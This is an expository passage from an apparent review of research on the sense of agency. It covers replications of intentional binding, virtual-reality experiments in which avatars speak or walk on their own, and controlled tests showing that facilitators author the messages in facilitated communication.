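In *Intentional binding without intentional action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) attempted this in virtual reality. Participants saw a virtual hand and a virtual button. In the active condition, the virtual hand copied their own as they pressed the button, and a device on their finger supplied the touch. In the fake condition, they kept still while the virtual hand pressed the button, and they felt the same touch. In the no-hand condition, the button went down by itself. Each time the button went down, a tone followed, and participants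 estimated the delay.

Participants judged the delay to be shorter in both the active and the fake conditions than in the no-hand condition. A Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that two conditions do not differ, favoured equal binding with and without an intentional act. In a follow-up described in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), people reported more agency in the active condition than in the fake one. The two conditions therefore produced the same binding despite differing in felt control. The team concluded that binding alone cannot reveal intention or agency.

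Wiesing and Zimmermann suspected that the equality was an artefact. When people are unsure how long something lasted, their estimates tend towards the average of what they have recently experienced, which could hide a real difference between conditions. They ran three experiments with 26 people in each. In the first, they grouped trials with the same delay together, which should have made people less unsure. In the second, they mixed the delays, as Suzuki and colleagues had done. In the fake condition of both experiments, everyone saw the same recorded hand movements. In the third, participants saw recordings of their own movements, as in the original study.

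| Average estimated delay (ms) | Active | Fake hand | No hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays grouped, shared recordings | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Delays mixed, shared recordings | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Delays mixed, own recordings | 378 | 410 | 411 |

Wiesing and Zimmermann reproduced the difference between the active and no-hand conditions every time, but never the equality between the active and fake conditions. People always gave longer estimates when they only watched the hand than when they pressed the button themselves. Watching the hand also produced no binding relative to the no-hand condition, and in the first experiment it made the delay seem longer.

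Their own explanation of the original result also failed. Grouping the delays did not detectably reduce the pull towards the average, and the difference between the active and fake conditions appeared whether or not they grouped the delays. They tentatively suspected the equipment. Suzuki and colleagues had tracked hands with an infrared camera that can lag and lose track of fingers, which may have made the start of the interval less certain.

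FORRT's *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as one failed replication. The equality between the active and fake conditions did fail to replicate, but the ordinary binding effect replicated. The advantage of the active condition over the fake one shrank from 64 milliseconds to 36 and then 32 as the design came closer to the original, though it was still statistically significant in the last experiment.

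Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding depends on intention after all. Their experiments do not establish this, because participants in the active condition also moved a hand and felt it move, so the difference between conditions could come from either the intention or the movement. According to the NeuroBanter post, the original study had the same weakness, because the team could not reproduce the feeling of a moving limb in someone who was keeping still.

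### When both conditions include a movement

Gutzeit and colleagues kept the movement the same and varied how responsible participants felt. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, publishing them before collecting data, and tested 40 people in each of two experiments. Participants saw four small pictures, two white and two that kept changing colour at random.

The first experiment made the usual comparison between acting and watching. Participants either pressed a key and saw a white picture turn yellow 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later, or only watched a picture appear and then turn yellow. They then reproduced the delay by holding down the space bar. On average, they held it 149 milliseconds too short when they had pressed the key and 79 milliseconds too short when they had only watched. The greater shortening after a key press is the standard binding effect.

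In the second experiment, participants pressed a key in both conditions. In one, a white picture turned yellow as before. In the other, they pressed the key for one of the flickering pictures, which then changed colour one last time after the same delay. The press caused this last change, but the picture had been changing all along, so the press seemed to have nothing to do with it. Participants who denied responsibility were therefore mistaken, though understandably.

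Participants still felt responsible for the yellow picture and not for the flickering one, but the binding effect disappeared. They underestimated the interval by 131 milliseconds when they felt responsible and by 143 milliseconds when they did not. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people compress the time between any events that seem to belong together, such as the parts of a single trial.

The null result is not conclusive. The researchers planned for an effect of half a standard deviation, but a 2019 review by Tanaka and colleagues put the average for interval estimates at 0.3, which a study of 40 people would miss about half the time. In a Bayesian analysis they had not preregistered, the data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one of roughly that size. The two conditions also differed at the shortest delay. Still, the 70-millisecond effect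 vanished once people pressed a key in both conditions, so it was probably due mostly to pressing the key.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, varied whether a movement was voluntary. Participants moved voluntarily, were moved passively, or stayed still while an outside event occurred, and then a sound or a visual event followed. The researchers made the three triggering events about equally predictable. Participants' estimates of the delay were no shorter for voluntary movements than for passive ones, and both were shorter than for the outside event. This suggests that the difference that mattered in many earlier studies was between moving and not moving.

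It also casts doubt on the 2002 comparison with magnetic stimulation. People knew when they were about to press a key, but the magnetic pulses came at random moments between 2.5 and 8 seconds into a trial. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kirsch and others that made involuntary movements as predictable as voluntary ones and found no difference in binding between the two.

If binding depends on moving and not on willing, the results of Wiesing and Zimmermann, of Gutzeit, and of Kong are consistent, since people in the fake condition did not move. Suzuki's result does not fit, because binding should have been weaker when the hand was still. None of the recent experiments is large, and each uses a different apparatus, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

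### Ratings and binding in the same people

If binding reflects felt control, people who report more control should generally show more binding. The evidence for this is mixed at best. According to *Beyond the “urge to move”* (2014), binding goes along with explicit judgements of control "in some cases", including a study by Ebert and Wegner. Grünbaum and Christensen collect other studies that found no relation.

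Mariano and colleagues had seventy adults in virtual reality switch on a lightbulb, either by pressing a button themselves or by letting an experimenter press their finger down on it. On every trial, participants estimated the delay between the press and the light and rated from 1 to 5 how much they had caused the light to come on. The avatar's hands copied the participants' movements for half of them and stayed still for the rest.

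Both groups claimed much more responsibility when they pressed the button themselves, but the binding results were quite different. With the still avatar, people compressed the delay more when the experimenter pressed their finger, at both 400 and 600 milliseconds. With the responsive avatar, they showed the usual effect at 200 milliseconds, compressing the delay more for their own presses, and the reverse at 600. If binding tracked felt control, people would have felt more in control at the longer delays when someone else pushed their finger, which is the opposite of what they said.

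One of the 12 correlations between ratings and binding was significant. People in the responsive group who rated their control higher also showed more binding at 200 milliseconds when they pressed for themselves (−0.48, where a negative figure means more compression). Mariano and colleagues conclude that the people with a still avatar had no implicit sense of agency, but this assumes that binding measures agency, which is in question. Those people moved voluntarily and said they had caused the light, so one could equally conclude that the measure had failed.

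Stronger binding is also not proof that people feel they caused an event. In Cai (2024), people controlled an avatar's hand and afterwards only watched it act, and they showed more binding while watching than before. The increase was accompanied by activity in brain regions involved in drawing inferences. Cai reads this as an illusory sense of agency without voluntary action. That might be right, but people who have learned what a hand does may also predict its effects better, or see more clearly that the hand causes them. Mahdinia, Lindor and colleagues (2024), in *Sense of Agency*, note recent findings that binding may come from memory. People give their answers only after both events are over, so they might remember the gap as shorter without having experienced it that way.

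### What a change in binding licenses

If a researcher finds more binding in one condition than in another, she can conclude that people judged the two events to be closer together in time. To conclude that intention was responsible, she also has to rule out differences in how people moved, what they saw and felt, how well they could predict the timing, and whether they believed the first event caused the second. Experiments that controlled for several of these have mostly found that the difference shrinks or disappears.

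Even if intention caused a difference in binding, that would not by itself show a difference in felt control, because a person who intends a movement may feel little control over its result, as many people do when they press a lift button. To use binding as a measure of felt control, researchers would need to show that binding and ratings of control rise and fall together in the same people across many conditions, which they have rarely done so far.

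Binding could still be some evidence that a person feels in control, because feeling that one caused something is one way of seeing a causal link. The strength of that evidence depends on how often binding appears without the feeling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that binding appears in 80% of cases where people feel in control and in 70% of cases where they do not. A researcher who initially thought felt control was 50% likely would raise her estimate after seeing binding only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%.

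That is too little to settle the disputes for which an implicit measure would be most useful, including those about artificial partners. For example, if participants in Wegner's smock experiment showed more binding when the instructions they heard matched the helper's movements, this would not show that they felt some control over the helper's arms rather than just saying they did, because the matching instructions also made the movements easier to predict.

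## Virtual bodies that speak, walk and reach on their own

In Suzuki's experiment, people kept still while a single virtual hand pressed a button. Other researchers have given people a whole virtual body, let them get used to it, and then made it speak or walk on its own. Afterwards, participants tended to say the act had felt like their own. In experiments on reaching, by contrast, the person moves her arm, the software shows a slightly different movement, and researchers test how large the difference can be before she notices.

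### Getting a virtual body

A participant wears a headset with a small screen for each eye. A tracker follows her head, and the picture shifts as she turns it, so she seems to be looking round a room. When she looks down, she sees a virtual body where her own should be. Researchers call this view from the virtual body's eyes a first-person perspective. A virtual mirror usually shows her the body's face. In many experiments, sensors record her movements and the computer makes the virtual body copy them.

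The virtual scene has to copy the wearer's movements precisely. Pritchard, Zopf and colleagues (2016) slid their headset 50 centimetres along a real desk to check that the virtual view moved the same distance (*Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues on Embodiment, Agency*). They also cite the manufacturer's advice that the picture should lag behind the head by less than 20 milliseconds.

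People readily come to feel that a virtual body is theirs, and movement seems to matter more than touch. In an experiment described in *Visual-Tactile and Visual-Motor Influences on Virtual Body Ownership* (2014), 60 people began with a body that moved when they did and with taps that they saw and felt at the same moment. Each person was then placed in one of four conditions, where the movement, the taps, both or neither stayed in sync. Matching movement contributed more to the illusion than matching taps.

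A participant who says she controls a virtual body is right while the body copies her. An illusion of authorship can start only when the body does something else.

### A body that speaks

Banakou and Slater (2017), in *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking*, revisit an experiment they published in 2014. The virtual body copied some participants' movements, while for others it moved independently except for its head, which always followed theirs. After several minutes the body's lips began to move and it spoke single Spanish words, such as "casa" (house) and "sopa" (soup), which participants heard through headphones. They had not expected this and stayed silent throughout.

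People whose virtual body had copied their movements reported feeling more strongly that they had been speaking. Those whose virtual body had moved independently said the voice seemed to come from somewhere in the room, according to ISPR's *Illusion makes people speak with voice of their avatar* (2014), a repost of a Discover magazine article.

Banakou and Slater also measured the pitch of participants' voices, which participants would be less likely to change on purpose. They had recorded a man and a woman whose voices were higher than those of average Spanish speakers, and raised the pitch of the recordings by another 10%. Participants read the words aloud before the session and again after the virtual body had spoken. The voices of people whose virtual body had copied them rose in pitch by an average of 15.00, compared with 0.07 in the other group. The 2017 paper doesn't include a unit,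 but if it is hertz, the usual unit for pitch, the rise is one to two semitones for typical adult voices.

That is a large effect, more than one standard deviation, but the experiment was small. ISPR reports 44 participants, while a table in the 2017 paper lists 21. The table may leave out the half of the participants who also wore a device that vibrated against the throat with each syllable. The vibration added to the effects.

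Both groups heard the same voice, so imitation alone does not explain why only one of them shifted. A difference in attention might explain it, because people can more easily ignore a body that does not move with them, and are then less likely to imitate its voice.

### Touch in place of movement

Participants in the first group had both felt that the body was theirs and controlled it for some minutes. In 2017, Banakou and Slater tried to produce the feeling of ownership without the control. They told 36 people to keep still except for their heads. For five minutes a virtual ball bounced on the virtual body's hands and abdomen, while vibrators on the same parts of the real body buzzed either with each bounce or at random. Participants then watched the body's face in the mirror as it spoke nine words, 14 times each, and afterwards rated ten statements from −3 to +3.

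Participants still felt that they were speaking. Banakou and Slater show the ratings only in plots, but they report that people agreed more with "it felt as if I was speaking out the words I heard" than with statements that the voice was their own or that it came from somewhere in the room. So people could feel that they were speaking without feeling that the voice was theirs, much as people who tapped a back-to-front wooden hand felt that they moved it but not that it belonged to them.

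Their pitch stayed about the same in the group with matching touch and dropped slightly in the other. With 95% confidence, the difference between the groups was between −1.16 and 4.38, compared with about 15 on the same measure in 2014. Banakou and Slater had earlier suggested that participants took the first few words for their own and prepared to speak in the same way, and that this preparation explained both their claim to have spoken and their higher pitch. They now think that the claim requires only the feeling of owning the body, and that the change in pitch also requires real control over its movements.

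The second conclusion depends on comparing two experiments done years apart. The equipment and the words were the same, but in the 2017 experiment no participant had a virtual body that copied their limb movements, so no group was expected to show the rise in pitch. A single experiment with both kinds of body would be better evidence.

The ratings in the 2017 experiment have a different weakness. Random buzzing was supposed to weaken the feeling of ownership, but it did not. Ratings of ownership, agency and speaking were about equally high in both groups, so people reported these feelings in every condition. Participants who wanted to be agreeable would have given similar answers. That explanation is less likely because people gave low ratings to a decoy statement about having two bodies, and the experimenters did not mention voices until the final questions. One of the agency statements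 was also a poor test. Participants rated whether they felt that the virtual body would move if they moved their real one, and most had no reason to doubt it because they had been told to keep still.

Touch has not always had this effect. In *Those are Your Legs*, 15 people rated how much they agreed that they seemed able to move a pair of virtual legs or objects. On the whole they neither agreed nor disagreed, with an average rating of 0.0 when the touches they saw and felt were synchronized and −0.4 when they were not.

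How people's voices change also depends on whether the voice they hear suits their virtual body. In *Embodiment in a Child-Like Talking Virtual Body Influences Object Size Perception*, adults had either a child's body or an adult's body scaled down to the same size, and heard their own speech altered to sound like a child's. Their sense of agency over the voice was high in all conditions, but their pitch later moved towards the child's voice only after they had the child's body. After the small adult body, it moved the other way, as it usually does when people try to correct a voice that sounds wrong.

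### Walking while sitting down

Kokkinara, Kilteni and colleagues (2016), in *First Person Perspective of Seated Participants Over a Walking Virtual Body*, sat 28 people on a stool and asked them to move only their heads. Participants knew that a virtual body would start to move forward, but not that it would walk. The body left a wooden cabin and walked towards some mountains for about four minutes, and their view moved with it. Twelve times during the walk, a ball appeared, signalling them to look at the legs for a few seconds.

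Everyone took the walk twice, once seeing the body through its own eyes and once seeing it walk slightly ahead and a metre to their left. For half of the participants, the view also swayed as a walker's head does.

People were far more inclined to say that their own movements had caused the legs' movements when they had a first-person perspective. Kokkinara and colleagues plot the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, without printing the values, but they report a coefficient of 4.4 for the effect of perspective. The odds of a rating being above any given point on the scale were therefore about e^4.4, or 80, times higher in first person. This estimate is rough, with a plausible range from about 20 to about 340. It measures the difference between the two conditions, not how high the ratings were.

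The swaying view made people feel less responsible for the legs' movements, perhaps because they had not made the sway either. In third person, however, it made them feel more as if they were walking, so feeling that you are walking is not quite the same as feeling that you are causing the walking.

After three minutes the path went up a steep hill. The researchers expected people who felt they were walking to react as if preparing for effort, and compared bodily responses on the hill with those on level ground. Skin conductance rose by 0.59 microsiemens with the first-person view and by 0.29 with the third-person view. Heart rate rose by 1.45 beats a minute in first person and hardly changed in third, a difference just short of statistical significance. Breathing did not differ reliably.

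This supports the ratings only modestly. Skin conductance also rose in third person, by half as much, even though people mostly denied causing the walking. When Kokkinara and colleagues asked whether the hill had needed extra physical effort, the answers did not differ reliably between the two perspectives. The rise may have been larger in first person because a hill that comes straight at the viewer is more exciting to look at.

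Others have since found the same pattern in people who keep still while their virtual body moves, but with a weaker sense of agency. *Repeated Exposure to Illusory Sense of Body Ownership and Agency*, a study of elderly people, concludes that agency over the walking was preserved "to some extent". *Neuroendocrine Response and State Anxiety Due to Psychosocial Stress Decrease* calls the sense of agency "feebler" than the feeling of owning the body. In both studies, people felt they owned the body when they saw it in first person but not in third person.

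### Reaching with a hand that software corrects

People can fail to notice that a virtual hand is not exactly where their real hand is. *Borders of physical self in virtual reality*, a review, describes a 2006 experiment by Burns and others in which the virtual hand gradually drifted away from the real one. On average, people noticed the drift at 45.4 degrees when nothing had alerted them to it and at 19.1 degrees when something had, though the review treats the comparison as inconclusive. In a 2009 experiment, people did not reliably detect shifts of less than 5 centimetres. They noticed shifts to the right better than shifts to the left, and shifts towards the body better than shifts away from it, but these differences were reliable only when the hand was close to them.

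These angles can't be compared directly with those in the earlier drawing and joystick experiments, where the software bent the path of a movement. But the effect of a warning matters for all such thresholds. Researchers who ask after every trial whether the hand was in the right place tell people what to look for, so they will measure a lower threshold than would apply to someone just using the system.

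The direction of the change matters too. In *Reaching articular limits can negatively impact embodiment in virtual reality*, software made the virtual arm reach either further or less far than the real one, and people noticed more often when it fell short. They detected the shortfall on 47% of trials when their own arm was still bent, and on 74% when their arm was fully stretched and the virtual one was not. An arm at the limit of its joints clearly signals that it is straight, and cue integration predicts that people will give more weight to a clearer signal.

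A virtual arm that falls short also makes its owner work harder, and people may notice it more for that reason. *Avatar error in your favor* tested this with fingers. Participants did a difficult task that required reaching targets with particular fingers, and the software sometimes swapped the finger that moved. Some swaps helped the participant hit the target, and others caused a miss. Participants were more likely to accept the helpful swaps as their own movements. This extends earlier findings that people reaching with the whole arm also tolerated helpful distortions better.

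So a person can move the wrong finger, see the right one move, and believe that she got it right. This resembles the students who claimed control over a light when they wanted it to come on, and vanity may play a part. *Avatar error in your favor* offers a simpler explanation, based on a theory by Logan and others that one mental process checks the details of an action, such as which finger moved, while another checks whether the intention succeeded. A helpful swap passes the second check, and people may use the first only when something has gone wrong. This could also explain why Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants, who got a straight line, did not know how their hands had veered to draw it.

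People can also disown their own movements this way. If software distorts what they see a little more with each reach, they adjust without noticing and accept the distorted movements as their own. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* describes studies in which researchers then showed people their actual movements, and they denied that these were theirs.

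A virtual arm can also influence the movement of the real one. In *Body ownership increases the interference between observed and executed movements*, participants tried to draw straight vertical lines while a virtual arm drew ellipses. Their lines bent towards ellipses, and more so when they saw the virtual arm as part of their own body. It is hard to say who caused these movements, because the participants moved their own arms but the software influenced the path.

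### A matching movement and a visible rival

In Wegner and Wheatley's theory, people feel they caused an act if it matches their thought (consistency) and has no other visible cause (exclusivity). Virtual hands and bodies let experimenters vary these conditions more freely than a smock and a mirror do.

Matching movement alone can apparently make people feel, to some degree, that a virtual object is part of them. Pritchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Ma and Hommel in which this happened even when the object participants could move was a balloon or a square. Whether the object looks like a hand seems to matter less when the person controls its movement.

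Hao, Ora and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Human Synchronous Hand Movements in Eliciting a Sense of Agency*, went further by letting participants see the other person who was moving. Thirty-two people opened and closed one hand while watching an experimenter do the same, either in time with them or following random sounds. On a scale from −3 to +3, the median rating for "I felt as if I was controlling the movements of the experimenter's hand" was 2 when the hands moved together and −2 when the experimenter's moved at random. The control statement, which participants were not expected to agree with, got about −1. Moving together also strengthened the feeling that the experimenter's hand was their own. People tended to agree that they felt as if they were looking at their own hand (medians of 1 to 2, against −2 or −3 with random movement), though they were less inclined to call the hand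 part of their body (medians of −1 to 0).

Participants reported much more control than those in Wegner's smock experiment, but they also had more reason to. The experimenter was following them, so closing their own hands caused the experimenter's hands to close, and their answers were partly right. The comparison with random movement does show that people reported more control when the movements matched, and that they claimed control even when they could see someone else making the movements.

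| What the person saw | Her own movement | Another possible agent in view | Did she claim it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual body speaking, after copying her | None | No | Yes |
| Virtual body speaking, after ignoring her | None | No | Much less |
| Virtual body walking, seen from its eyes | None | No | Yes |
| Virtual body walking beside her | None | A separate body | Much less |
| Experimenter's hand keeping time with hers | Matching | The experimenter | Yes |
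| Experimenter's hand moving at random | Not matching | The experimenter | No |

The two walking conditions come close to testing exclusivity. The legs moved the same way in both, but in third person people more often said that the virtual body belonged to someone else, which would make that other person a rival cause. However, changing the perspective also changes how the legs look and where they seem to be, so the difference can't be attributed to the rival cause alone. *Toward Enhanced Teleoperation Through Embodiment* reports a study in which first and third person produced the same sense of agency. If people there were steering the virtual body themselves, as seems likely, seeing it respond to their commands would have been enough evidence that they controlled it, and perspective would have mattered little.

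### Claims with no command behind them

The speaking and walking bodies are a problem for the comparator model for the same reason as Brøsted's participant who claimed a line without moving her hand. There was no motor command to predict from. People should also have felt that their own legs and throats were still. Kokkinara and colleagues suggest that an intention to walk may form once the virtual legs start moving, because whenever people have looked down and seen their legs walking before, they have been walking. They predict that a less automatic act would not have the same effect unless the experimenters had first given people the idea. Banakou and Slater's virtual body spoke unconnected words, and people claimed them even though saying such words is hardly automatic. But participants had read the same words aloud at the start of the session, which could have given them the idea. Neither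 team tested this.

That reading also helps Wegner's theory, in which a thought must come before the act. Nobody could have thought of the first word just before hearing it. Later, participants knew that there were only nine words, and the body spoke one about every two and a half seconds, so they may sometimes have expected the right one. This would not explain why people whose virtual body had not followed their movements claimed much less authorship, since they had read the same words and heard them in the same voice.

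Banakou and Slater explain the effect as an inference, roughly "this is my body, it is talking, so I must be talking." In her thesis, *The Impact of Virtual Embodiment on Perception, Attitudes, and Behaviour* (2017), Banakou argues that the findings fit current theories of agency if those theories account for both ownership and real control. That seems right for cue integration, which can treat owning the body as one more sign of authorship, though someone would first have to measure how reliable that sign is.

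A person could also draw this inference without feeling anything, since she knows that she is on a stool in a laboratory. She may simply be playing along with statements that begin "it felt as if". Kokkinara's participants saw both perspectives and filled in the same questionnaire after each, so they may have been more likely to play along than those in the 2014 speaking experiment. The rise in pitch is harder to explain this way, but it disappeared when people felt ownership of the virtual body without controlling it.

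Jahanian Najafabadi, Longo and Liepelt (2026), in *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan*, argue that when people feel a tool or artificial limb to be part of themselves, their brains predict its movements better and their sense of agency grows. They also recommend combining ratings with behavioural and bodily measures, because either can change without the other. In the speaking experiments, feeling that the virtual body was their own was enough for people to say that they had spoken, but only those who had controlled the body later spoke differently. If artificial limbs are similar, a patient's report that a new hand feels like hers would be a poor guide to how well she has learned to use it.

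## Facilitated communication: crediting one's own words to someone else

Participants in the speaking experiments claimed words that a virtual body had said while they sat silent. Helpers who practise facilitated communication make the opposite mistake, sincerely believing that messages they write themselves come from someone else.

Practitioners use facilitated communication with people who speak little or not at all, often because of autism, cerebral palsy or an intellectual disability. A helper, called the facilitator, sits with the client at a keyboard and supports the client's hand, wrist or elbow. She steadies the pointing finger and draws the arm back after each letter. She is told to let the client choose the letters. Rosemary Crossley, an Australian teacher, developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication*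 (2022), which defends the method, says the original aim was independence, with helpers withdrawing their support as clients became more skilled.

With facilitated communication, clients who had never said a word seemed to type sentences and even long reports. Baker's *Facilitated Communication* describes children without language or reading skills who suddenly seemed to write poetry and solve complex maths problems. Thousands of people took workshops in the method in the early 1990s.

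### Two people, two pictures

Nobody can tell by watching who is choosing the letters, because the two hands move together. But researchers can give the two people different information and see whose ends up in the text.

Wheeler, Jacobson and others tested facilitated communication in 1993 at the O.D. Heck Center in the United States. A screen kept the facilitator from seeing the picture in front of the client, who then tried to type what it showed. On some trials the facilitator also saw a picture, either the same one or a different one. According to the study's abstract, which SUNY Cortland reproduces, clients could not do the task without help. When the two pictures differed, the only correct labels typed were for the facilitator's picture. If a client saw a cup and the facilitator saw a hat, for example, any correct label was "hat".

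The researchers had fully expected to find some objective evidence that the messages were genuine, according to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, an article on a website run by critics of the method.

Other teams showed clients an object or gave them a message while the facilitator was out of the room, and the clients could not type about it afterwards. *Controlled Studies*, on the same critics' website, summarises a test of 11 people in familiar surroundings with staff they knew. When the facilitator knew the answer, the typed answer was correct. When she did not know it, or could not see the keyboard, the clients produced only three correct or partly correct answers between them. Because the setting and staff were familiar, these results are harder to attribute to anxiety about a strange test.

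A few researchers still defend the method. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a 2021 report on a single case, uses motion sensors to dispute that the facilitator is the only author. A 2023 paper makes the claim in its title, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*. Even if both are right, a client could help move the hand or affect the style of the text without deciding its content. The clearest evidence that the client is the author would be a correct message about something the facilitator didn't know. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report that successive reviews have found no empirical support for the claim that the texts come from the clients.

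### When people believed the messages

Families who thought they were hearing from their children for the first time later learned that the words had probably come from a facilitator. Baker says that about 8% of children typed that someone had sexually abused them, and that they did so only with a facilitator's help. Such messages led to prosecutions in the United States. They were not evidence for or against abuse, because they could contain only what the facilitator knew, feared or imagined.

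A McGill University article on the harm done by the method describes a case in which a client's supposed consent came through facilitated messages, and another in which a mother was convicted of her son's manslaughter. In each case, someone took a text as a disabled person's own words when that person may have had no say in it.

### Forty students and a training video

Some facilitators could have been lying, but hundreds of people have reported a strong impression that the client was writing, and Saloviita and colleagues note that facilitators were surprised to learn that they had written the messages themselves. Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues (1998), in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, tested whether people with no stake in the method would make the same mistake.

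Researchers taught facilitated communication to 40 college students with a commercial training video. The students then facilitated for a confederate, whom the researchers described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak. All 40 produced responses that they credited at least partly to her, and most credited the responses entirely to her. The researchers had given the students information about her, most of which she did not know, and 89% of the students produced responses that matched it. Telling students about the controversy over the method made no difference to their responses.

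So people can make this mistake without years of devotion to a client. But the students had reason to trust the method, because a training video had just taught it to them as one that works.

### Pressing "yes" for somebody else

In *Clever Hands*, Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) simplified facilitated communication to two keys, marked "yes" and "no". In their main version, 19 students each worked with a confederate posing as another student. The experimenter described facilitated communication as a popular technique and said the study would test whether people could read each other's small muscle movements. The participant put two fingers on the keys, and the confederate rested two fingers on top of them.

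The participant and the confederate both put on headphones. The experimenter told the confederate to think of an answer to each question without pressing anything, and told the participant to sense which key the confederate wanted and press it. The participant heard 50 questions. Twenty were easy, such as whether a year has 15 months, five were harder, and 25 were about the confederate's life, such as whether she was a vegetarian. The confederate heard only the question numbers and the prompt "Answer please", so she could not have conveyed an answer through her fingers.

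Participants got 87% of the easy questions right and 60% of the harder ones. Someone answering by coin toss would get 17 or more of the 20 easy questions right only about once in 800 attempts. On average, participants attributed 36% of the influence on the answers to the confederate. Wegner and Wheatley, who cite an earlier report of the work, put this figure at 37%. Every participant attributed some influence to her, and six of the 19 attributed more than half.

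Two more experiments varied what participants believed about the method and whether the partner touched them.

| Situation | People | Easy questions right | Influence credited to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, partner's fingers on theirs | 19 | 87% | 36% |
| After a film presenting the method as widely accepted | 66 in the two film groups | 82% in the two film groups | 41% |
| After a film debunking the method | (as above) | (as above) | 24% |
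| Partner's fingers on theirs | 31 | 92% | 43% |
| Partner seated apart, facing away | 39 | 94% | 32% |

The films changed how much credit people gave, but not how often they were right. People who had seen the favourable film were also more likely to report feeling a pulse in the partner's finger just before responding. The effect of touch on credit fell just short of statistical significance.

In all three experiments, the number of easy questions a participant got right was unrelated to how much credit she gave her partner. Wegner and colleagues conclude that one process puts a person's knowledge into her answers and a separate process determines whom she credits for them.

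### Whether the answers were out of control

Wegner and colleagues think participants gave the right answers unintentionally. But participants could have given them on purpose. If a participant has to guess how another student would answer when asked whether a year has 15 months, her best guess is "no", which is also the correct answer. People who assumed that their partner knew the easy answers did get more of them right.

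To test this, the researchers told some participants in the film experiment that their partner was hearing the questions subliminally, too quietly to notice. These participants were less sure that the partner knew the answers, but they got as many questions right as the others did and gave the partner as much credit.

The researchers had also run a version without a partner. They asked 64 Harvard students to answer easy and hard questions as randomly as possible, and the students got 82% of the easy ones right and 54% of the hard ones. People waiting for trains in Boston got 90% of the easy ones right. Offering another group a $50 prize for the most random answers did not help. Its members got 64% of all the questions right but thought they had gotten only 52% right.

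People's knowledge clearly affects answers that are supposed to be independent of it, but it is less clear how far they could prevent this. In a class of 16 that first discussed randomness for five minutes, the score on easy questions was only 64%, so some of the effect may have come from people misunderstanding the task.

### A plausible rival

Wegner's theory explains why participants credit their partner through exclusivity, the condition that a person sees no other possible cause of the act. A participant who hears the question about the 15 months thinks "no" and then presses "no". Her thought came first and matched what she did, so she should feel that the answer was hers. But another person's fingers are on hers, and the experimenter has told her that this person is silently answering too. She therefore sees a second possible cause of the key press and credits part of the answer to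 her partner.

People can credit their own actions to a partner who does nothing, as long as the partner seems a plausible cause. The film experiment supports this most directly. The partner did the same thing in both groups, but people credited her with 41% of the influence when they had reason to think the method worked and 24% when they did not. Wegner and colleagues note that even the debunking film did not reduce the figure to zero. However, the experimenter told that group afterwards that the method might still work with people who had no disabilities, so they still had some reason to credit her.

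The comparator model does not easily explain this result. The participant sent the command to press the key and felt it go down as expected, so according to the model the action should have felt entirely her own. Perhaps it did, and she was sure that she had pressed the key but unsure who had chosen it. The question about influence was about the answers, not the movements. The sense of having moved and the sense of having decided may depend on different evidence.

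The 36% probably overstates how much credit people gave away for answers they knew. The rating covered all 50 questions, and half of them were about the partner's own life. Someone who doesn't know whether her partner is a vegetarian may well think that a faint pressure on her finger decided her answer. The number also depends partly on demand characteristics, as Wegner and colleagues acknowledge. A student is unlikely to report that she sensed nothing when an experimenter has told her to sense her partner's answers.

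Still, most of the students in the experiment by Burgess and colleagues gave the other person all the credit for the answers, while most of Wegner's participants gave themselves the larger share. One likely reason is that Wegner's participants pressed the keys with their own fingers, whereas in facilitated communication the client's hand does the pointing. Wegner and colleagues suggest feedback as another reason. Facilitators see words appear on a screen, which strengthens their belief that the client is communicating, but the participants who answered yes-no questions never learned whether their answers were right.

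### Tables, boards and pens

The title *Clever Hands* alludes to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Its trainer, Wilhelm von Osten, leaned forward when someone asked a question and straightened up when Hans had tapped the right number of times, and Hans responded to these movements. Von Osten vehemently denied this, even after an investigator explained it to him.

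Table-turning, a craze of the mid-nineteenth century, worked in much the same way. People sat round a table with their hands on it and waited for a spirit to move it. After a while it often did move, sometimes round the room, though the sitters were convinced they were not pushing it. In 1853 the physicist Michael Faraday placed force-measuring devices between the sitters' hands and the table, and found that their hands were moving it.

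Believers credit a spirit with the messages that a Ouija board spells out. The closest controlled test is the I Spy experiment, which used a shared board modeled on the Ouija board. Its participants made the opposite error and took someone else's action for their own. This may be partly because they knew that stopping the cursor was part of their job, while Ouija players expect the pointer to move without them.

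In automatic writing, people write without feeling that they are willing their hand to move. Ganos, Ferguson and colleagues (2025) describe a related experiment on hypnosis in *Voluntary and involuntary motor behaviours in the varieties of religious experience*. People usually perceive a voluntary key press as starting slightly earlier than a passive movement. When a hypnotist suggested that their finger would move by itself, participants judged their own voluntary presses to start at about the same time as passive movements. Ganos and colleagues argue that nobody would think to fake such a shift. They are probably right, but judgements of time are indirect evidence of how a movement feels, and pressing a key is far simpler than writing a page.

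Researchers disagree about how people produce these actions. In the nineteenth century William Carpenter proposed that merely thinking of a movement can cause it, without any awareness of intending it, and called this ideomotor action. Burgess and colleagues apply the idea to facilitated communication, and found that students' responses correlated with how readily a pendulum moved in their hands. Wegner and colleagues reply that ideomotor movements are small and brief, while facilitators produce whole conversations. They think facilitators type in the ordinary way and are wrong only about who is doing it. Diane Twachtman-Cullen, who observed real sessions, saw a startling amount of open helping, and facilitators say that they sometimes type the first letters of a word to get the client started, or finish a word once they can guess it. This evidence supports Wegner's account for long messages,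 but it does not rule out small unintended movements.

### Which way the error runs

In both I Spy and facilitated communication, two people had their hands on the same device. I Spy participants took credit for some of what their partner did, while facilitators credited their own words to the person they were helping. So producing something jointly does not always lead people to overestimate their part in it.

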